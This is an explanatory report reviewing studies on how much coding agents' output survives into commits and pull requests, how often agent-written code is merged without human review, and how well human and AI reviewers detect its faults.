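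Ziegler and colleagues warn against judging a tool by its acceptance rate alone. A company could raise the rate by cutting each suggestion in half, because a user who wanted the whole suggestion would then accept twice. The rate correlated only weakly with how productive users felt (0.24), but the persistence measures correlated even less. Their explanation is that a suggestion can be a useful template even if the programmer rewrites it. An agent's draft may be useful in the same way, even if people discard the code.

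### How SWE-chat measures survival

Agents write whole files and often revise them several times, so counting accepted suggestions no longer works well. Baumann and colleagues instead replay every edit the agent made, in order, and label each line according to whether the agent wrote it or it was there before. They then compare the result with the commit and calculate two rates:

- Coding efficiency = agent lines in the commit ÷ all lines the agent wrote × 100
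- Code survival rate = agent lines in the commit ÷ agent lines present when it finished × 100

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 lines during a session but replaces 100 of them, leaving 900. The person commits 600 of those unchanged. Coding efficiency is 600 ÷ 1,000, or 60%, and the code survival rate is 600 ÷ 900, or 66.7%. The survival rate is higher because its denominator excludes the lines the agent replaced.

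These values come from the September 2026 release. The last three columns show what happened to the lines that did not reach the commit, each as a share of everything the agent wrote.

| Sessions | Coding efficiency | Code survival rate | Agent replaced | Person deleted | Person rewrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 59.4% | 65.4% | 8.1% | 29.8% | 2.7% |
| Collaborative | 55.9% | 62.6% | 9.3% | 31.7% | 3.1% |
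| Vibe coding | 65.0% | 69.9% | 6.2% | 26.7% | 2.1% |

People deleted about eleven times as many of the agent's lines as they rewrote. They seem to have mostly kept or deleted the code, and edited little of it by hand.

Users who commit an agent's code unchanged may have rejected its earlier attempts. Baumann and colleagues note that agents typically replace their own lines after the user objects and asks for something different. Suppose a programmer reads 1,000 lines, finds 100 faulty, has the agent replace those with 100 better ones, and commits the result. The survival rate is 100%, although she read everything and had a tenth of it corrected. Coding efficiency falls only to 91%, because the agent wrote 1,100 lines and she kept 1,000.

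### How reliable are the SWE-chat figures?

The rates cover only the 47.7% of sessions that Baumann and colleagues could clearly match to committed lines. They had to leave out many cases in which several sessions contributed to one commit, so long projects with overlapping sessions may be underrepresented.

Some code counted as deleted may survive in another form, for example if the person moves it to a different file and adapts it. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand. In 92 cases the code did not reappear in any form, in 4 it reappeared with few changes, and in 4 the commit contained something similar. If these proportions hold for all deleted lines, counting every partial match as kept would raise coding efficiency by only about 2.4 percentage points, to 61.8%.

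Missing sessions could matter more, because SWE-chat leaves out those in which the person abandoned all of the agent's work. Nobody knows how common these are. The true efficiency would be 53.5% if they accounted for a tenth of all agent-written lines, and 47.5% if they accounted for a fifth.

The change over time is also hard to interpret. Coding efficiency rose 15 points between the April 2026 release, when it was 44.3%, and the September release. But the number of repositories also rose, from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. The growth of vibe coding is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because efficiency is only 9 points higher in vibe coding than in collaborative sessions. Better models, different users and different projects could all have contributed. Following the original 205 repositories through to September would separate some of these causes.

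The higher rates in vibe coding are also ambiguous. Baumann and colleagues say the agent's output may have suited users' needs better, or users may have scrutinised it less. Although users kept more of the code in vibe coding, the median cost of the model's processing was higher, at $2.71 per 100 committed lines compared with $0.92 in collaborative sessions, and the median time was about twice as long. Users also typed more instructions per committed line when vibe coding, which suggests that many of them were actively directing the agent, although they could have done this without reading the resulting code.

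### Pull requests merged with a single commit

Pull requests show what happens after the developer has committed the code. Watanabe and colleagues collected 567 pull requests labelled "Generated with Claude Code" from the tool's first two months in early 2025. They compared these with 567 unlabelled pull requests by the same developers in the same 157 projects. Some pull requests in this human comparison group dated from up to ten months earlier.

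| | Claude Code | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 567 | 567 |
| Merged | 475 (83.8%) | 516 (91.0%) |
| Merged with a single commit | 261 | 302 |
| Single-commit share of merged | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| Single-commit share of all | 46.0% | 53.3% |

The difference in merge rates was statistically significant, but the difference in the single-commit share of merged pull requests was not. Merged pull requests that these developers wrote themselves had a single commit about as often as the AI-written ones, so the 54.9% share doesn't suggest unusual trust in AI-written code.

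A closed pull request doesn't always contain bad code. Of the 92 Claude Code pull requests that projects did not merge, 59 were closed without explanation. Another 11 were closed in favor of a different solution, and 5 were opened only to trigger automated checks.

When developers revised a Claude Code pull request, the later commits changed almost as many lines as the original submission had (a median of 94%, compared with 121% for human pull requests). Nearly half of the revised pull requests received a bug fix, and 29% received changes to documentation. This suggests that someone found real problems, at least in these pull requests.

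A single commit is still an imperfect sign that nobody revised the code. Watanabe and colleagues point out that a developer may edit the agent's code before committing it. In SWE-chat, people deleted about 30% of the agents' lines before the commit. A developer can also amend the original commit and upload it again, which leaves a single commit even though the code was revised.

Extra commits can also be misleading, because they don't necessarily correct the agent's work. About 15% of the revised Claude Code pull requests gained new features, and 21% received routine housekeeping such as a new version number. The agent may also have written the revision, since Claude was credited as a co-author of later commits in 41.1% of the revised pull requests. The number of commits therefore doesn't show whether a person rewrote anything by hand or whether a reviewer read the code.

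Some researchers use "survival" for a different measure, what happens to code after it is merged. *Will It Survive?* (2026) describes work by Xia and Miller, who followed lines of code in 182 repositories. Agent-written lines disappeared at 1.11 times the rate of human-written lines, a difference small enough to be chance, but the agent-written lines needed more corrective maintenance. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) describes another comparison, in which all the added lines survived slightly more often in human commits than in any agent's commits. The studies it reviews count lines, files, commits or whole pull requests, over periods from three days to many months, so their survival rates are not interchangeable.

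### Acceptance and reading in METR's 2025 trial

Few studies measure both how much AI-written code people accept and how much of it they read. A METR trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), measured both for 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each of 246 tasks. Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster.

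They accepted fewer than 44% of the code generations in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. This figure leaves out three developers who used their own subscriptions. Accepting a generation was often only the start of the work:

- 75% of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code.
- 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.
- All of them said they needed to modify it.

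These answers are self-reports, but the researchers also labelled screen recordings of the developers' work in steps of about ten seconds. On tasks where AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. This supports their claim that they checked the code, though it can't confirm that they read every line. They maintained mature projects with strict standards, so they had strong reasons to be careful.

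The 44% and SWE-chat's 59% or 65% measure different things, so they don't show that acceptance has risen. Becker and colleagues counted whole generations, and treated one as accepted even if the developer later rewrote half of it. SWE-chat counts lines and checks them at the commit.

The tools have also changed since the trial, in which developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet and had to accept or reject proposed edits in the editor. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent edits files in the project folder directly, so there may be no acceptance to record. Developers also depend on the tools more. When METR (2026) tried to continue this research, many more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more now than it did in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change.

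*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), which covers more than 100,000 GitHub developers, estimates that autocomplete raised their commits by 40% and that autonomous agents brought the total increase to 180%. If commits stayed the same size, a developer who wanted to read every line would have nearly three times as much code to read.

### Do experienced developers accept more?

In a 2025 study of tens of thousands of Cursor users, Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, found that more experienced developers accepted agent edits at a higher rate. Schulz's summary, *The productivity impact of coding agents*, published by Cursor, reports that each additional standard deviation of experience was associated with an acceptance rate about 6% higher, relative to the average. If the average were 50%, for example, this would mean 53%. For short completions, junior developers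 had the higher acceptance rate.

Schulz suggests this may be because experienced developers are better at giving the agent context, more confident in their ability to judge its code, or more likely to give it well-defined tasks. Findings about planning support the idea that skill in directing the agent matters. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that experienced developers in Sarkar's study more often asked for a plan before any code, and that people who planned first accepted more of the agent's edits.

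Some experienced developers may still be checking less. Schulz notes that acceptance depends both on how well the code matches what the user wanted and on the user's standards. The study also found that companies merged 39% more pull requests after Cursor made its agent the default, with no significant change in the share they later reverted. That is mildly reassuring about quality, but it compares companies, so it can't show whether the experienced developers who accepted more code had read it more carefully.

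### Good code, unread code or both?

A simple formula shows why a survival rate alone can't settle this question:

share kept = *r* × *k* + (1 − *r*) × *u*

Here *r* is the share of the agent's code that people read, *k* is the share they keep of what they read, and *u* is the share they keep of what they don't read. A survival rate of 70% could come from people who read everything and keep 70% of it, or from people who read half the code, keep 40% of that half, and keep all of the unread half. The agent's code would be much worse in the second case, but the commits would contain the same proportion of its lines.

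In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 experienced developers work with agents. Nine, all working within their own expertise, carefully reviewed every change. Three, all working on unfamiliar tasks, did not necessarily read the code but closely watched the agent's decisions and the program's behaviour. The remaining developer wrote the code himself and used the agent mainly for explanations.

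Five of the nine developers who reviewed every change made corrections by instructing the agent, and the other four edited the code by hand. SWE-chat's method would record the agent's corrected lines as unchanged, even though the developers had read them. Huang and colleagues also surveyed 99 developers, who said they modified agent-written code about half the time. These proportions may not hold elsewhere, because people may be more careful while researchers are watching and most survey respondents came from AI-related projects.

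Developers may keep code unchanged because it is good or because they didn't read it, so researchers need separate evidence about reading and quality. Editor records could show whether a developer opened the diff, which parts appeared on the screen and for how long. Screen recordings like those in METR's trial add detail, but an open file doesn't prove that the developer understood it. Researchers could also ask developers to explain a few randomly chosen changes.

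Someone who doesn't know whether the developer kept the code should judge its quality, because tests alone are not enough. In a small study by METR (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of tasks, but none of the pull requests that METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge as it stood. That model is now old, but the result shows that code can pass tests and still fall well short of a project's standards.

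A randomised comparison could connect the two kinds of evidence. Developers would work as usual in half of their sessions and read the whole diff before committing in the other half, and independent reviewers would judge the code from both. If the survival rate fell sharply when developers had to read the diff, they had been keeping code they would have changed had they looked at it. If the rate stayed the same and the reviewers found few faults, the code was probably good enough to keep. If the rate stayed the same but the reviewers found many faults, the developers were missing them even when they read the code.

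## How often is AI-written code merged without human review?

Estimates of how often agent-written pull requests go without visible human review range from about 1% to 84%. They differ mostly because the studies covered different projects and months and counted different things as a review. All the estimates miss people who read a change but left no record of it.

### Why the choice of projects reverses the result

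*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests from GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% were reviewed only by AI tools, and a person visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

These figures suggest that people check agents' work very little, but it was slightly more likely than human work to have a review in projects where the dataset contained both. In those projects, 28.9% of agent-written pull requests had no review, compared with 34.5% of human-written ones.

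| Pull requests | Number | No recorded review | AI tools only | A person took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-written, all projects | 33,596 | 61.4% | 22.7% | 15.9% |
| Agent-written, shared projects | 9,616 | 28.9% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
| Agent-written, other projects | 23,980 | 74.4% | 15.4% | 10.2% |
| Human-written, shared projects | 5,574 | 34.5% | 34.7% | 30.8% |

Shared projects are those with both agent-written and human-written pull requests. Subtracting their figures from the totals shows that the other projects supplied 71% of the agent-written pull requests and rarely reviewed them. Some of these projects may have only one developer, with nobody else to review the code. Others may have had human-written pull requests that the dataset missed, because it contains only a sample of them. The 61.4% figure therefore depends as much on which projects people use agents in as on how they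 treat the code.

In shared projects, the extra reviews on agent-written pull requests, compared with human-written ones, came from AI tools. The share with visible human participation was almost the same for both kinds (30.1% and 30.8%), so the result doesn't mean that people check agents' code more carefully than each other's. However, about 26% of human comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Most of the rest fell into a broad category that includes detailed criticism but also "thanks" and "LGTM" ("looks good to me").

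Duma and colleagues' count also included unmerged pull requests, so these figures do not show how often code is merged without review. Projects often decline to merge a change that no person has reviewed. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 pull requests and found that projects merged 45.2% of those reviewed only by AI tools and 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. Human review may have helped changes get merged, or people may have chosen to review the more promising ones.

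### Silent reading and approvals by agents

Duma and colleagues classify every pull request without comments as unreviewed, because they cannot identify silent approvals from the records. Silent approval is probably most common with small, sound changes that need no comment. The share of pull requests that somebody read could therefore be far above 16%.

Approval records can also overstate human review. In *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup, analysed the company's own merges. The company required approval from an account other than the author's, and from 3 October 2026 all 263 merges into the main version, excluding automated dependency updates, met that requirement. But 71 of them (27%) were approved only by a Claude Code session using the lead's account, and GitHub recorded each approval as an ordinary one by the lead.

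In some of these 71 merges, the lead had made the decision and the agent passed it on. In others, the lead had left the decision to the agent, but nobody recorded which merges were which. The other 192 merges had approvals from the two engineers, one of whom also used agents to draft reviews. This case shows that a team can satisfy a two-person rule on paper while one person directs both the agent that writes the code and the agent that approves it, though a single startup can't show how common this is.

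### Review of agents' work became more common in late 2025

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University study, analyzed the full pull request histories of 2,860 public repositories that contained both agent-written and human-written work. Among merged agent-written pull requests, the share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026. The share for human-written pull requests stayed at about 14%.

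The share of repositories with agent-written pull requests that merged all of them without human review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026, so the fall was not confined to a few large projects. In every month, the median project merged almost none of them without review, so a minority of projects accounted for most of the unreviewed merges.

Projects that merged some changes without review seem to have chosen which ones partly by risk. They left 69% of agents' changes to tests unreviewed, compared with 41% of refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and 25% of bug fixes. The rate for human-written changes was between 8% and 14% for every type. A faulty test can hide mistakes in later changes, since teams use tests to check everything else, but skipping review of tests may look safe because users never run them.

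It is unclear why review became more common. Projects may have tightened their rules after early experiments, or the projects that adopted agents later may have been stricter from the start. Following a fixed set of early adopters would help separate these explanations. The median time to merge an agent's pull request also rose, from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours. That is consistent with more review, although the pull requests may have spent much of the extra time in a queue.

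### Does the person who directed the agent count as a reviewer?

The reviews counted in this trend can come from the person who asked for the code. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted merged pull requests by who took part in the discussion.

| People who took part | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
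| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The shares of pull requests in which nobody took part are higher in this table than the recent 12% and 14%. The table covers the whole period and gives every project equal weight, regardless of how many pull requests it had.

For an agent-written pull request, "the author" means the developer who invoked the agent. By that definition, 25.4% of agent-written pull requests had independent review (4.6% + 20.8%), about half the 48.0% for human-written ones. If the agent counts as the author instead, the developer's review counts as independent, and the agent-written share rises to 65.5%, well above the human-written share.

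The higher figure is a reasonable estimate of how often a person looked at code they had not written. That person can notice a slip that the agent missed. The lower figure, 25.4%, is the better estimate of independent review, which should also check the developer's own decisions. A developer who misunderstood what customers needed will probably approve code that correctly implements the mistaken request, and code review is meant to catch such mistakes too.

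The account that opens the pull request can also affect the count. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79.0% of merged pull requests made by a person working with AI received no outside review or comment. Among those made by AI alone, only 1.3% closed without a comment or review from a contributor. Part of this gap may come from how comments are classified, since remarks from the developer directing an agent count as outside feedback only when the agent works through its own account.

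Developers also tend to merge agent-written pull requests themselves. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the same account submitted and merged 77.5% of merged agent-written pull requests, compared with 57.6% of merged human-written ones. This is a sign of weaker separation between author and reviewer, but it doesn't show how many reviews were missing, because a colleague may still have approved the change before the merge.

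### Do reviewers become less careful with practice?

Agents' work could receive more reviews while each review becomes less thorough. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews from January to July 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths.

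| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The remaining reviews contained comments without a verdict. The rise in approvals is smaller, from 30.1% to 36.8%, when comparing the first and second halves of each person's reviews. About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change.

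Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers paid less attention as agents' code became familiar. They found that approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, which suggests that reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

This doesn't rule out the possibility that the agents improved, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. All four main agents in the study received updates in 2025. An improved agent would get more of its own code approved without affecting how often other code is approved.

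The fall in comments doesn't show that reviewers became less careful either, because better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust an agent would have kept inspecting its code as closely as before, but the number of comments depends on how many problems reviewers find as well as how much effort they put in. A statistical model linked the rise in approvals to reviewers' experience rather than the calendar date, but the two increase together for each reviewer, so their effects are hard to separate. A better test would be to add known faults to pull requests and see whether experienced reviewers miss more of them.

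Agarwal and colleagues say their trend runs opposite to this one, but both can be true. Suppose a project first reviews 50 of every 100 agent-written pull requests, with 1.01 comments per review, and later reviews 88, with 0.79 comments per review. Total comments per 100 pull requests rise from about 50 to about 70, even though each review has fewer comments on average. The two studies also barely overlap in time, because the period Yu and colleagues study ends in July 2025, around when the fall in unreviewed merges began.

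### The same amount of comment on more code

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) studied merged pull requests in 2,135 public AI research software repositories belonging to 224 organisations. They compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. They detected no AI-written pull requests in the earlier period.

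The share of pull requests that people reviewed changed little. Throughout, someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when each contributor was weighted equally.

Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of review comments per 1,000 changed lines fell to 36% of its initial level for pull requests that showed traces of AI, and to 46% for those that did not. The second group probably includes some AI-written code, because Bodkin and colleagues could detect AI only where it left a visible trace.

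Bodkin and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign of reduced attention, but reviewers may be writing about as many comments as before. The median regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code in 2026 as in early 2024. If the number of comments stayed the same while the amount of code grew that much, comments per line would fall to 35% of the earlier level. This comparison is rough because the code figure is a median for regular contributors, while the comment figure covers all reviewed pull requests. It suggests that individual reviewers may be working as hard as before while each line of code gets less than half as much attention.

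People were least likely to review pull requests from the most prolific accounts. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts that had at least 300 pull requests merged in a single quarter, typically with the help of automation. The share of these accounts' pull requests that people reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to a low of under 30%. Among repositories that stayed active throughout, it fell less, to about 40%.

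### What developers say about their own reviewing

Interviews and surveys can capture code reading that leaves no trace on GitHub, but the answers depend on whom the researchers ask. Of the 13 experienced developers whom Huang and colleagues watched, nine reviewed every change. The typical participant had the agent carry out fewer than two steps per prompt, so there was usually little new code to read at once. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether the same people would read everything after the agent had worked unattended for an hour.

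A very different picture comes from Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2025), in *Vibe Coding in Practice*, a review of 101 blog posts, articles and similar sources. They collected 132 accounts of how people checked AI-written code:

- 36% described skipping checks such as tests and review.
- 29% described testing or editing the code by hand.
- 18% described trusting the code without verifying it.
- 10% described leaving the checks to the AI.

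One source could supply several accounts, so these are not shares of developers. Fawzy and colleagues also studied vibe coding and deliberately excluded experienced developers who checked their code carefully. The 36% therefore describes a practice that people chose partly because it involves little checking, and can't be compared directly with the nine out of 13.

People who review other people's pull requests say they are more demanding. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. About 74% said that such pull requests had moderately or significantly changed what they expected from communication during review.

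The respondents wanted a clear reason for the change, a limited scope and evidence of testing beyond the project's automated checks. They also wanted a person who would answer questions and take responsibility after the merge. If these were missing, they were more likely to put off the review or reject the change, but they didn't reject code simply because an AI had written it.

They may struggle to maintain their standards, because 78% also said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. These are self-reports from people who chose to answer a survey about review. Projects that merge agents' work without looking at it may have no reviewers to survey.

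### How long would it take to read everything?

The volume of code can make full review impractical. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how one engineer supervised Claude as it translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, into Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines of code, and the translation took 11 days.

SmartBear, a company that sells code-review software, advises reviewers to read fewer than 500 lines an hour. If the new version was about as long as the old one, reading it at that rate would take:

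535,000 lines ÷ 500 lines per hour = 1,070 hours

That is almost 27 40-hour weeks for one person. To finish within the 11 days at eight hours a day, an engineer would have to read about 6,100 lines an hour, or 100 a minute. The engineer could not have read the whole translation carefully in that time, but other people may have read parts of it later.

A translated program is unusually well suited to being merged without a full read, because developers can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. A new feature has no old version to compare against, so someone has to decide whether its behaviour is right.

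*Harness engineering* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal product for which the team wrote no code by hand. The product grew to about a million lines in five months, which would take about 2,000 hours to read at SmartBear's rate of 500 lines an hour. People could review pull requests but did not have to, and agents took over almost all of the reviewing.

The same problem arose on a small scale at Bashi AI, where an engineer approved a chain of eight agent-built pull requests within ten minutes, each with a written review. The pull requests changed 1,325 lines in total, which would take more than two and a half hours to read at 500 lines an hour. The engineer may have started reading earlier. The engineer also told Manji that agents draft such reviews while the engineer checks their findings.

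### What teams rely on instead

Teams that no longer read every line usually still apply human judgment, but to something other than the code. Anthropic merges more than 30,000 changes a day, and reviewing each for one minute would take 500 hours. Its engineers review the intent of a change instead of every line, according to Manji. The company has also moved its automated testing to after a change is merged but before it reaches users.

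Bodkin and colleagues cite a similar approach described by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. Cherny says Anthropic has reached a stage where it relies on automatic reviews and on control over what agents receive as input, and people step in only for exceptions. Some people at OpenAI rely on human review just as little. Daniel Selsam, a researcher there, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

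According to one of Bashi AI's two engineers, agents and automated checks read the code line by line, run the tests and confirm that earlier suggestions have been applied. The engineer decides whether to block a change, what needs follow-up and what the final review will say. Both engineers told Manji that their reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data. In one case, one of them ran a test five times and it failed three times, although the project's automated checks had passed.

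A person who checks an agent's findings this way may never see the problems the agent missed, and more careful work by the engineer would not fully fix that. The approval process can also lose the conditions a reviewer sets. The same engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that someone first fix a misleading figure, but GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix.

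Other teams reserve human review for the changes that could do the most harm. In the blog posts and online discussions that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, some practitioners require a person to approve changes to security, login systems or central data structures, but accept routine changes after automated checks. This uses reviewers' time well if the team can recognise risky changes in advance, but it offers less protection when a routine-looking edit has unexpected effects elsewhere.

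Agarwal and colleagues also found a recurring concern that developers who stop reading code gradually lose their understanding of the system. If they do, a team may save time on each merge but struggle to fix the program when it breaks, and its members may get worse at reviewing the changes they still read.

Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" to test that understanding directly. Independent experts would choose a piece of work at short notice and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If nobody could explain an important part, the organisation would have to pause releases that depend on it.

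Audits need to cover only a sample of the work. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷). If 5% would fail, the same chance would require 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues designed the audits for companies developing the most advanced AI, and no company has yet tried them. The audits would not replace checking each change, because a team can understand its system well and still merge a faulty line that nobody has read.

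## How well do human and AI reviewers find faults in AI-written code?

Researchers have mostly tested how people respond to code labelled as AI-written. They have done much less to measure how many of an agent's real mistakes human reviewers find. AI reviewers are easier to test in large numbers. In a November 2026 experiment, the best of them stopped just over half of the faulty changes that had already passed a project's tests.

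### Does an "AI-generated" label change the review?

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked where 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations looked while reviewing four Python files. The files averaged 77 lines, and each review lasted up to ten minutes. People had written all the code before October 2021, but the researchers labelled some passages as the output of an invented AI tool. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others, so the comparison separates the label's effect from the quality of the code.

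Participants looked at labelled passages for longer. The difference was negligible for very short passages, about 5 seconds (33%) for six lines with nested conditions, and about 15 seconds (60%) for a more complex passage of 25 lines. Their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length with or without the label. Because longer jumps suggest skimming rather than line-by-line reading, Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants did not read the labelled code more thoroughly, although many said they had.

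The label also showed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used the prompt in their review. Some of the extra time may have gone into comparing the code with the prompt, which reviewers might do however much they trust AI.

Khojah and colleagues planted faults in every file, such as wrong variables and faulty checks, but did not measure whether participants found them. They cite an older study in which people who looked at faulty code for longer found more bugs, so the extra time may have helped.

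In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), 385 participants reviewed a set of changes and accepted or rejected a proposed revision to the code. The revision was correct or incorrect, the code was simple or complex, and the label was "human" or "AI". Participants accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect, either overall or in combination with complexity. An experiment of this size could miss a small effect, but probably not a very large one.

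Earlier experiments gave mixed results, according to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). In a study of 37 students that combined eye tracking with brain imaging, participants accepted pull requests slightly less often when the label named a machine as the author, in this case an automated repair tool that predated large language models. In a 2024 laboratory study of 28 people, those who knew that a language model had written the code put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better at repairing it.

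The 2024 study also gives a reason to label machine-generated code, because its participants could not reliably recognise it on their own, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes. But knowing the source increased their workload, and reviewers may stop noticing a label that appears on nearly every change in a project.

That study comes closest to testing people on real AI-written faults, because its participants worked on code generated by GitHub Copilot. However, their task was to repair the code, not to decide whether to merge it. The other label experiments can't show whether agents' mistakes are harder to spot than people's, because the eye-tracking study merely labelled code as AI-written and the larger experiments compared decisions about labels. The 1,053 testers who approved most of the dangerous commands were judging single commands, not code.

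A more direct experiment would collect real faults from agents and from human programmers, match them for size and difficulty, and give them to professional reviewers without saying who wrote what. Comparing how many of each kind the reviewers found would show whether AI-written faults are harder to detect. Labeling half of the changes with their source would show whether knowing it helps.

### What evidence do reviewers say they trust?

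Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners matching questions about pull requests written by people and by AI.

| Reviewers' answers | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Usually approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Usually approve once they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Run or inspect tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
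| Rewrite part of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Block approval if they can't verify part of the change in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |

Respondents were less willing to treat tests as sufficient evidence for AI-written code than for human-written code, but they were more likely to run or inspect the tests when the code was AI-written. These answers are compatible, because a reviewer who doubts a test suite has good reason to look at what it checks. Overall, respondents reported using an average of 2.9 kinds of check for AI-written code and 3.0 for human-written code.

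*Who Pays the Review Cost?*, by Rahman and colleagues, also draws on 239 practitioners and found the same reluctance after a change had passed its automated checks. For refactoring, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI-written change without further explanation, and 21 were more willing. The gap may overstate the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI-written changes always came second and asked specifically about explanation from a human.

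The survey describes what reviewers think they do. The eye-tracking participants' belief that they had read labelled code more thoroughly is a reason not to take such answers literally. The survey questions also placed human-written and AI-written code side by side, which may have encouraged respondents to describe a difference. If reviewers really do reason through every critical case, they should catch more faults, but the survey didn't require respondents to find any.

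### Why faults in AI-written code can be hard to see

Of the 225 respondents who answered an open question in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 158 said AI-written pull requests were harder to approve. Their most common reason, given by 40% of the 158, was that the AI lacked knowledge of the project, such as earlier design decisions or undocumented rules. Code written without this knowledge may be correct in itself but duplicate an existing component or break an assumption elsewhere.

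About 27% mentioned large or sprawling changes. Older research on human-written code supports this concern. Reviewers in a controlled experiment were more effective on smaller changes, and historical records link larger changes to longer reviews with fewer messages. A reviewer of a large change has to keep more of it in mind to notice when two distant parts conflict. The eye-tracking experiment allowed ten minutes for 77 lines, or about 460 lines an hour, but people reviewing an hour of an agent's work often have far more code and less time per line.

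Faults are also harder to notice when the code looks polished, and 29% of the respondents who found AI-written changes harder to approve said such code can look right while being wrong. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, give an example that they found in the output of all seven language models they tested. A program in the C language that needs to store *n* whole numbers typically asks for *n* × 4 bytes of memory, in one ordinary-looking line. If the computer does the multiplication in 32 bits, any result of 4,294,967,296 or more wraps round and starts again from zero:

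1,073,741,825 × 4 = 4,294,967,300, which wraps round to 4

The program then reserves room for one number and tries to store more than a billion, overwriting the memory past that space. The line is valid code, so a reviewer has to notice the missing check to catch the fault. Blain and Noiseux think the models learned the pattern from C code on the internet, which mostly lacks the check too, so human-written code can contain the same fault.

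In an experiment described in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025), programmers attempted a coding problem and then received an AI-generated solution with or without comments. Comments significantly affected how much of the solution programmers adopted, whatever their expertise, even though comments don't change what the code does. The experiment didn't measure fault-finding, but comments could plausibly affect a reviewer's judgment in the same way.

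Unusual code is harder to judge when the reviewer doesn't know the reason for it. A game developer in the eye-tracking study assumed that a person who wrote something strangely complex probably had a reason, but found the same complexity suspicious in an AI-written function. In the survey, 71% of respondents said they ask the author to clarify difficult logic in human-written changes, while 50% said they ask the person who prompted the AI when the change is AI-written. That person may not know why the agent chose a particular design.

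Showing reviewers the prompt restores some of this information. Seven participants in the eye-tracking study compared the code with the prompt to check whether the AI had done what the code's author asked, and one described asking authors about mismatches. Khojah and colleagues recommend keeping prompts available alongside the code, including the whole conversation when there were several messages.

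When an agent writes tests for its own code, the tests can repeat its misunderstanding of the request. Suppose a shop wants free delivery on orders of €50 or more. The agent reads this as more than €50, and tests its code with orders of €40 and €60. Both tests pass, but neither checks an order of exactly €50, for which the customer is wrongly charged for delivery. Someone who wrote tests from the original request, without seeing the agent's code, would be more likely to try €50.

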